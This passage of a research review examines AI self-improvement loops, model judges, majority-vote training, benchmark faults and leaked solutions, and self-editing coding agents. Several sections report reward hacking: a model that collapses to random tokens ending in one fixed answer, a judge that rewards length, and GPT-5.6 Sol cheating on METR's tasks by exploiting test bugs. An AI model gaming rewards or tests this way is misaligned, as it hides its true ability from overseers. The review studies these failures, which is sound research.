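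Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators that are guaranteed to be sound, such as a program that checks formal proofs, and call the rest judges. They rank the signals a loop can learn from, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that self-improvement has been stronger where the signals were stronger.

Scores from a model can come from three arrangements:

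- *A separate judge:* one model writes and a different model scores. The judge makes mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones as the writer.
- *Self-judging:* one model does both jobs under different instructions.
- *Agreement:* the model answers the same question many times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct. Nothing in the loop assesses the answers themselves.

### A model that scores its own training data

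Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the founding example of a self-judging loop. They started with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. This gave them version 1. Each later version came from the following steps:

1. A fixed model writes new user requests.
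2. The current version writes four answers to each request.
3. The same version gives each answer a score from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and the loop takes the average.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.
5. Training on thousands of such pairs makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer it scored highly.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
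|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of an answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The model got better at judging as well as writing, although it received no new scoring examples after version 1. Team members also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which version had produced them, and they too preferred the later versions. So the loop probably produced answers that readers prefer.

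It is less clear that the model became more capable. Its answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the higher win rate. Its scores in mathematics and science fell slightly. Its judging also remained weak at the top of the scale, where the loop relies on it most. When version 3 gave an answer full marks, people had ranked that answer first only 43.2% of the time. Each request had 2.85 answers on average, so an answer picked at random would have ranked first about 35% of the time.

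### Longer answers, familiar styles and the judge's own writing

A judge can be right most of the time and still push a system towards longer answers. Suppose quality and length are independent and normally distributed, and the judge's score is quality plus half the length, each measured in standard deviations. This judge puts 85% of pairs in the right order, slightly more than version 3 did. If a loop keeps the highest-scoring of four answers, the kept answers are on average 0.92 standard deviations better than a typical answer, but also 0.46 standard deviations longer. The next round starts from these answers and makes them longer still.

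A preference for a certain style may come from the scoring instructions. Yuan and colleagues' instructions give the fourth of five points only if the answer is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so a correct answer in another voice could score lower than a worse one that sounds like a chatbot. The format of the instructions also affects how often the model agrees with people. With these instructions, before the model had seen any scoring examples, it ranked 65.1% of pairs as people did, but only 26.6% with another five-point scale that described the scores as quality levels.

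The evidence that judges favour their own writing is mixed. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found only limited signs of models preferring their own answers to those of other models or people. It cites another in which models favoured machine-written answers over human ones more strongly than human evaluators did. Familiar wording may play a part, as in the earlier translation experiments on self-bias. The 2026 translation study that Chen and colleagues cite also suggests this, since revision moved texts towards the reviser's usual style instead of correcting the draft's errors.

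### One model as author and judge of essays

Pan and colleagues tested whether a judge's scores stay in line with human ratings while a model revises a text. They used 23 personal essays from college applications, all written before such models were in common use. One instance of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and a second instance of the same model rewrote it. The process lasted five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

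For comparison, the team hired 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them rated each version using the same written criteria as the model, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. Another instance of the model, the "offline" judge, also scored each version without access to the earlier drafts or comments, and it had no influence on the revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The offline judge stayed close to the human raters throughout, so the inflation didn't come simply from using a model as a judge.

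The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores seems to have come from the history that author and judge shared. Each was given either one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores rose above the human scores when both were given the same number of rounds, more so with three than with one, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed. Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and a judge built on the same model and given the same text misinterpret the criteria in the same way.

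One run, printed in full, shows how little a score may depend on the text. The judge first gave an essay about leading a speaking team 5 out of 10 for its details, commenting that it lacked "vivid sensory descriptions". The author changed the wording but added almost nothing to see or hear. The judge then praised the vivid sensory descriptions and raised the score for details to 8. The next revision added two sentences about leadership at the end, and the score rose to 9. The revision after that repeated the essay word for word, and the score fell to 7.

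GPT-4 did better. Its scores were still too high in the middle rounds, but the human ratings rose towards the end. Both models are now old, and stronger judges may drift less. Even so, avoiding shared history is easy, because a loop can give the final version to a fresh instance that hasn't seen the drafts. This won't remove errors that every instance of the model makes. Human raters are imperfect too, since training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing to people.

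### Training on the majority answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, scored solutions by agreement alone, without a judge. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The most common final answer counted as correct, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 if it didn't. The team trained the model on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those collections.

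At best, the method roughly doubled the model's accuracy. On two of the collections, it did as well as training with the true answers. To see how a model can gain from its own votes, suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the right answer is the most common one, appearing in 60% of the solutions. On the other 40, one wrong answer appears in 50% of the solutions and the right answer in 20%.

| | Average agreement with the majority | Accuracy |
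|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 44% |
| After training, if the model always gives its majority answer | 100% | 60% |

Accuracy rises by 16 points without any outside information. But a vote among the untrained model's answers would already have scored 60%, and on the 40 harder problems accuracy falls from 20% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that under this kind of reward, the model's most likely answer to a question becomes certain, whether or not it is right.

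The result was worse on DAPO, the largest collection, with 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy on the test problems rose about as fast as in the run with true answers and peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps. Then it fell sharply, while the measured reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write an essentially random string of tokens followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question. Solutions that all end in the same answer agree perfectly, so they earn the highest possible reward. The run with true answers kept improving slowly over the same period.

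Shafayat and colleagues found three remedies:

- *Stopping early.* A labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.
- *Fixing the labels in advance.* When the untrained model's majority answers served as labels for the whole run, training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy.
- *Using easier problems.* Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse through three passes over the data. The size of the majority could identify these problems, so this needed no true answers.

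Later experiments have repeated the failure more often than the success. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority voting led to sharp declines in three models, including two from the newer Qwen3 family. Its own method, which checks whether answers to a question and a rephrased version of it agree, stayed stable. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares voting with true answers on a set of competition problems and finds that agreement grew much faster under voting, but accuracy did not increase to match.

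The broadest of these trials, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), compared several Qwen and Llama models. At first, only models with extra training in mathematics improved through majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding models for confidence in their own answers led to collapse in every setting.

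Two of their other results are more encouraging. A Llama model did learn from majority votes after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning, so the outcome depends heavily on the model's prior abilities. Fixed labels also did surprisingly little harm when they were wrong, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% incorrect labels. The number of wrong labels may therefore matter less than whether the model can change the labels by changing its answers. All the models named here have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger ones might behave differently.

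### When checking is easier than producing

A model can learn from its own scores if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Finding a proof means searching through many possible chains of steps, whereas checking one means following a single chain and asking whether each step is valid. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a quantity, the *generation–verification gap*:

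gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that scores them, and J is the average true quality of the answers. The expression f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers weighted by g's scores, for example by dropping every answer that scores below a threshold. In self-judging, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model writes 128 answers to a problem and 64 are right. It accepts 48 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 75% are right, up from 50% of all the answers, so the gap is 25 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible. Here the largest possible gain is 50 points, so the relative gap is 0.5. If the model had accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, both gaps would be zero because its scores would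 not have helped select right answers.

They prefer this measure to the change in a model's results after training, because training can raise results for other reasons. For example, a model may only learn to write its answer in the format the test expects.

The size of the gap varies with the task and the model:

| Task | Gap |
|---|---|
| School and competition mathematics | Positive for medium and large models that explain their scores; zero or negative for the smallest |
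| Reasoning beyond the model's ability | None for most models |
| Facts the model has rarely met | None, because it can neither recall nor confirm them |
| Facts it has met a moderate number of times | Large, because it can confirm but not recall them |
| Facts it has met very often | Small, because it can do both |
| Essays and other creative work | Probably positive, but hard to measure |

In mathematics, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in a model's original training. For facts, the table follows Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre in *The Future of Facts* (2026). They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on share prices and basketball scores.

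This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that most models couldn't improve themselves on information retrieval. One explanation is that Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether a model rejects wrong answers supplied by someone else. In a self-judging loop, the wrong answers are the model's own, and a model that gives a false date will probably also confirm it. A self-check could also let outdated statements through, because after a fact changed, the models gave the new answer but often still confirmed the old one.

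*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that creative work may be much easier to judge than to produce, because a text must be both good and new. It adds that the judge is only approximate for such work, so selecting texts by its scores raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good result.

Checking an answer sometimes appears to be harder than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which language models were better at writing checks for software tests than at telling which checks were correct.

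Even where a gap exists, a loop benefits from it only if it uses the right kind of score. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model improved least at mathematics and logical reasoning, although mathematical solutions are relatively easy to check. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to their starting data, which contained few such problems. The scoring may also have contributed, since it was based on whether an answer was relevant, helpful and well organised, not on whether each step followed from the last. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) therefore has the model judge individual steps.

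The gap also shrinks over rounds of self-improvement. Song and colleagues found that it fell to about zero within a few rounds, in both large and small models, while the answers became less varied. This is to be expected, because training on accepted answers removes the mistakes that the model can recognise and leaves mostly those it accepts. A better judge widens the gap again, which is a reason to use a separate, stronger model as the judge.

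### When a self-given score carries information

A system's score for its own answers is informative about quality if the answers it accepts are better, on average, than its answers overall. A builder can test this by having people mark 200 of the current version's answers. If 50% of all the answers and 75% of the accepted ones are right, the score is useful. If the figures three rounds later are 70% and 71%, the version has improved, but selecting answers by its score now barely raises the share that are right. Each test needs fresh answers, because the current version may make different mistakes from earlier versions.

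The rate at which the system's verdicts agree with human ones can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with people 90% of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict.

A mediocre judge can still be worth using. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), the gain from keeping the best of N answers is

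gain = ρ × E[max_N]

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's score and the true quality, and E[max_N] is what a perfect judge would gain on average. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore deliver half the possible gain, and in a simulation with 4,096 answers it delivered 50.2%. But this assumes that the correlation stays the same however hard the system searches. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* itself argues that every judge without a formal guarantee fails under enough optimisation. The collapse on DAPO fits that view, while the runs with easier problems or fixed labels show that a loop can make useful gains before it reaches that point.

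The score is more trustworthy if the system can't change the standard during the run, which is a reason to use labels fixed in advance and a judge that hasn't seen the drafts. A self-rewarding model changes its judge in every round, so a 4 from version 1 and a 4 from version 3 may reflect different standards.

Finally, a few true answers have to come from outside the loop. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, to decide when to stop training. At an accuracy near 50%, a sample that small has a standard error of almost 4 points. It can reveal a collapse, but it can't distinguish a 2-point gain in the latest round from a 2-point loss.

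## Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. In coding benchmarks, a test program usually runs the submitted code and checks that it does what the task required, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model and anyone can repeat the measurement. Coding benchmarks also suit systems that rewrite their own scaffold, because rewriting a scaffold is itself a coding task.

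### An agent that edits its own code

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a benchmark test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The language model never changes. Each of 80 iterations makes one new agent:

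1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of being picked and a large number of children lowers it, but no agent's chance is ever zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more tasks. Otherwise the program discards it.

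The archive lets the search continue from an agent that scores below its parent. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, and a loop that kept only agents that improved on their parents would have ended that lineage.

The team ran the system on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, and on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in several programming languages.

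| Test | Seed system | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search and 7.3 points lower on the full set. The standard error of the 50-task score is almost 7 points, so luck in choosing the best of many versions could explain the difference. The full-set score is still more than double the seed agent's.

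Many of the new features were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view specific lines of a file and replace a single passage, instead of viewing and rewriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

Two control experiments tested which parts of the design mattered. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so improvements never helped produce further improvements. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The second had no archive, and each agent built on the latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system beat both. The first control matters more here because it shows that the gain didn't come only from giving a language model 80 chances to redesign a scaffold. A useful third control would give the seed system as many attempts per task as the final agent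 makes.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents under conditions that had played no part in the search:

| Change of conditions | Seed system | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

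The first two rows show that the new scaffold works with more than one language model, but their scores come from the same benchmark as the search. The third row is better evidence of a general gain, since the agent doubled the seed's score on tasks of a different kind. The 4.5-point gain in the fourth row is small, only about one standard error if that test used 200 tasks, as the tests with other models did.

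In a side experiment, the team tried to use the same process to reduce hallucination, where language models make things up. One version scored higher on the hallucination measure without fixing the problem. A coding score can also rise without an improvement in the ability it is meant to measure, though for quite different reasons.

### Leaked solutions and faulty tests

Jenny Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had reviewed, and described all of its tasks as solvable. OpenAI, which had created this set in 2024, published an audit on 23 February 2026 that contradicts the description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of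 them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The auditors picked problems that were difficult for a strong model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so there may have been little room left for real improvement to raise it further.

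OpenAI also found that solutions had leaked into training data. The problems come from public repositories that many AI developers train on. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that had seemed almost impossible, and its chain of thought for one of them included a memorized detail from the project's release notes that the tests required. When OpenAI used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, each reproduced the original fix for some tasks or their exact wording.

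Leaked solutions raise scores more when the tests are faulty. For example, a test may require a function name that the task description doesn't mention. A model that has memorised the original fix can supply the name, but a programmer working only from the description can't guess it and fails the test even if the code works.

Leaked benchmark solutions alone don't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, because the seed and the final agent used the same language model, so any solutions it had memorized were available to both. The new tools and repeated attempts might still have made memorized solutions easier to retrieve. Leaks are a greater problem for a system that trains its own weights, because its later versions can memorize solutions during the run that the seed hadn't.

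Replacing the benchmark solves the problem only if the new one is better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken too. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### One model, three results

An agent may pass by breaking the rules even when the tasks are sound and secret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher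 rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The first treatment is METR's usual one. It underestimates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do and produces a figure far outside the range that the tasks can measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that these tasks take humans between a few minutes and a whole day. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval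 is so wide.

METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR also notes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them might change the result even if the model stays the same.

In a self-improvement loop, cheating also affects which version is kept. Suppose version A solves 50% of the tasks honestly, while version B solves 45% honestly and cheats on another 20%. If the evaluator catches half of the cheating and counts it as failure, B scores 55% and replaces A. Later versions are built from an agent that is worse at the tasks and more likely to cheat. If the evaluator caught three quarters of the cheating, both versions would score 50%.

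### Training on random rewards

A score can also rise on valid tasks, without cheating, because training has brought out an ability that the seed system already had. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Spurious Rewards*, where they trained language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Such training normally rewards correct answers, but some of their runs rewarded answers at random.

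Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. A developer who saw only the 21.4-point gain would probably have concluded that the training had taught the model mathematics, although the random rewards contained no information about mathematics.

The result doesn't hold for all models or tests. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. The review lists three competing explanations.

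Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a part of the training method that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. The limit is proportional, so it restrains rare tokens more than common ones. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% gets no further push above 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason in program code, among other things, and that happens to work well on these problems.

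*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the test problems had leaked. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark free of leaks, only correct rewards led to stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also holds that random rewards activate memorised answers, and it looks for the parts of the network involved. But it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

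The third explanation is that the effect depends on the model's strength. Its supporters calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. These experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

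Part of the gain may come from a poor starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* notes that the untrained Qwen model does much worse when test questions are in the official chat format, so its initial ability was probably underestimated. The version already trained to follow instructions gained only marginally. In a critique of several such experiments, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outperform the untrained model with a better prompt, which requires no further training.

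Random rewards can serve as a control too. If they raise a score by 21.4 points and true rewards raise it by 29.1, knowing which answers were right added only 7.7 points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training with random rewards to measure a model's dormant ability. In one experiment, the inputs were meaningless strings of tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction was included, so the instruction itself seems to prompt useful behavior that random updates can then reinforce.

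A gain that comes from bringing out dormant ability is still useful to the model's users. But once training has brought out what the seed model could already do, further rounds of the same method may produce no more gains.

### One attempt or many

Giving a model several attempts at each problem is another way to look for dormant ability. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. *Pass@k* is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a certain problem with probability p in each independent attempt, then for that problem

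pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. Training can therefore raise pass@1 substantially on problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

Self-improvement can also raise pass@1 while reducing the number of problems a system can solve even with repeated attempts. Suppose the old version solves half of the problems 60% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Suppose the new version solves the first half 90% of the time but never solves the second half.

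| Attempts | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

With one or two attempts, the new version is better. From the third attempt on, the old one is.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Ting Wu, Li and Liu (2024) tested whether self-training leads to this kind of narrowing. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the models' own answers, which they checked against known solutions. Pass@1 rose on all four benchmarks, usually levelling off after four or five rounds. For example, the best of three training methods raised Mistral-7B's score in school mathematics from 61.8% to 72.8%.

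Ting Wu and colleagues then collected the problems that a later version of Mistral-7B solved and the first version had missed, and gave the first version up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them. The team concludes that self-training had mostly made the model better at selecting right answers it could already produce.

This test is uninformative for the CommonsenseQA benchmark, which has five options per question, because 64 random guesses will almost certainly include the right one. The results for mathematics and programming are more informative, although wrong reasoning can sometimes produce the right number.

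Other measures got worse as pass@1 rose. The model's answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. After training on school mathematics, two of the three methods lowered accuracy on a separate set of algebra problems. The third raised it, but mainly on easy problems, and the gap between easy and hard ones widened. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simple self-improvement pipelines, which consistently raised the target score while weakening other abilities that nobody was tracking.

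Yang Yue and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts.

Two replies dispute the extent of this narrowing. *ProRL* (2025) reports that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that solved some problems the untrained model failed in every attempt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k counts answers that are correct by luck. When an attempt counted only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. The narrowing is therefore probably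 a common but avoidable result of this kind of training.

The choice between pass@1 and pass@k depends on whether something can pick out the right answer. A user who reads one reply benefits only from pass@1, but a loop that can check every attempt with a test program benefits from pass@k, since it can learn from one success among 64 attempts. Such a loop can limit its own future improvement if it raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. The Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents made several attempts and chose among them, which brought their pass@1 closer to the language model's pass@k without changing the model.

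### Tests that every version passes

A benchmark stops being useful when it is *saturated*, meaning that every version passes nearly all of its tasks. Only tasks that one version solves and another fails help rank the two, and a saturated benchmark has hardly any. Suppose the old version solves 98% of 500 tasks and the new one solves 99%. The new version fails half as often, but the difference is five tasks, or about 1.3 standard errors, and could easily be due to chance.

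Faulty tasks cause the problem sooner. On SWE-bench Verified, honest solutions may raise the score only to around 84%, and any gain beyond that is more likely to come from leaked solutions than from better programming.

When every version of a system scores near the maximum on a benchmark, or every version scores zero, a self-improvement loop that relies on those scores chooses between versions by chance. Switching to a harder benchmark makes the differences between versions visible again, but 80% on the old test can't be compared with 25% on the new one. Keeping the seed system and rerunning it on the new test provides a new baseline.

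### A cheap score during the work and a hidden one at the end

A loop needs a fast score to guide its work, but that score becomes less reliable as the loop selects by it. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, deal with this by keeping the working score apart from the final one. Their benchmark, dated August 2026, asks agents to improve the algorithms that train AI models. It contains ten research repositories, each with its own algorithm, and every attempt goes through the same steps:

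1. For four hours, an agent with one powerful graphics processor may change the code and check a cheap proxy score as often as it likes.
2. The agent hands in its code and nothing else. Any model it has trained stays behind.
3. The code runs from scratch for up to twelve hours.
4. An evaluator that the agent has never had access to measures the resulting model.

The original algorithm goes through the same run, with the same evaluator, hardware and time limit, so any difference in the result must come from the agent's changes to the code or from chance.

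The ten tasks have different units, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best possible value scores 1. For most tasks, a result better than the original's converts to

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) / (best possible − original)

On one task, for example, the best submission raised accuracy in recognising images from 68.6% to 70.1%, which converts to 0.143.

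Six systems, run at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250. In 124 attempts (43%), the score was below 0.1, meaning that the agent made the algorithm worse, even though it could check the proxy throughout. Nineteen of those attempts produced no usable model. On a task about training a small model to write code, only two of the 29 combinations of system and effort level clearly beat the original algorithm.

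Chi and colleagues also classified the agents' changes in the 263 submissions where they could do so. Of these, 141 altered only how the training ran, for example its length or settings. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by altering the quantity that training minimises. These scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems changed how the model learned more often, so the comparison doesn't prove that these changes caused the higher scores. They also cite an experiment with autoresearch, in which the agent's edits were much like a search over settings and did worse than two standard methods for such searches.

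The low averages may understate the agents' ability, because the best possible value is often a theoretical limit. A model that predicts text, for example, would reach it only by predicting every word with certainty, which no algorithm can do. A score of 0.25 could therefore be a large share of what is achievable.

One task also raises some averages. In it, agents train a model to play the puzzle game Sokoban, and several reached a perfect score of 1 by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of an ideal player's moves. The rules allowed this, but the method works only where a program can already find the best move, so it is a narrower advance than the score suggests. Without this task, the average of the best single configuration falls from 0.288 to 0.209.

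The two scores also aren't fully separate, because on some tasks the proxy uses a sample of the final test data. Agents could never measure a candidate with the final evaluator, but they may have seen some of the examples it uses. This setup is weaker than a fully held-out test, but much stronger than letting the system select changes by the same score it later reports.

### The case for executable tests

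Tests that run code remain harder to satisfy by appearance alone than any other common proxy. A longer answer, a confident tone or a familiar style can earn a higher score from a judge model or a hurried reader, but a program with a sorting error fails its tests even if its comments are well written. Chen and colleagues note that almost all the new output-revising systems they survey base their criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running code.

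People can also inspect such tests. OpenAI's reviewers could point to the line that required an unmentioned function name, and METR could recalculate its result under three rules because it had a record of each attempt. A judge model's preference for long answers can't be traced to a specific line in this way. Flaws in coding benchmarks may be well known partly because they are easier to find than flaws in other measures.

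This advantage covers only what the tests check, and they usually ignore whether code is easy to maintain. An agent that can run code can also tamper with the test. For coding systems, the most convincing results therefore come from a test that the agent could neither access nor use for selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gained 14.7 points on Polyglot after a search on SWE-bench.

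## The ability to produce better successors

The version that scores highest on a benchmark isn't always the best one to build on, because its own score doesn't show its metaproductivity, the quality of its descendants. Suppose a system has produced two versions, P and Q, and each goes on to produce two children:

| Version | Own score | Children's scores |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 51 and 52 |
| Q | 45 | 58 and 60 |

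A loop that keeps only the higher-scoring version keeps P and reaches 52. It would have reached 60 with Q, but it has to choose before Q has produced any children.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an agent's current score to indicate how well it can produce better successors. Jenny Zhang and colleagues argue that a better coding score also shows a greater capacity for self-improvement, because an agent modifies itself by writing code. This is plausible, but improving an agent also involves working out what is wrong with it, which coding benchmarks don't test directly.

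### Judging a version by its descendants

In biology, a *clade* is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, apply the idea to coding agents that edit their own scaffolds. They define the *clade metaproductivity* of an agent a as

CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′) ], where a′ ranges over C(T_B, a)

T is the family tree so far, and T_B is the tree when the budget runs out. C(T_B, a) is the clade of a in that final tree, and U(a′) is the share of tasks agent a′ solves. E averages over the ways the search might go. Clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in the clade at the end of the search. This form assumes the search can identify the best agent. The general form uses whichever agent the search would select. If the search ended with the children in the table, the value would be 52 for P and 60 for Q.

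Wenyi Wang and colleagues prove that a system with the exact value of this quantity could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that each modification uses one unit of budget and that finding proofs uses none. The last assumption removes the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine. The theorem applies only to the exact value, which a real system has to estimate.

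The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the tests so far in an agent's clade:

estimate = tasks passed in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

If every agent in the example has attempted 100 tasks, P's clade has passed 153 of 300, or 51%, and Q's has passed 163, or 54.3%. The estimate ranks Q first, but it is an average, whereas the definition depends on the best descendant. A version that scores 45 and has children scoring 30 and 70 would get only 48.3%. To compensate, the system gives more tests to agents that are doing well. If the child scoring 70 had attempted 300 tasks and the child scoring 30 only 20, the estimate would rise to about 62%.

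The system chooses parents by a random draw that favours clades with high estimates but still gives clades with few tests a chance. After every test, it decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. Under its rule, 800 tests allow for about 55 agents, an average of fewer than 15 tests each.

### How well present scores predict later success

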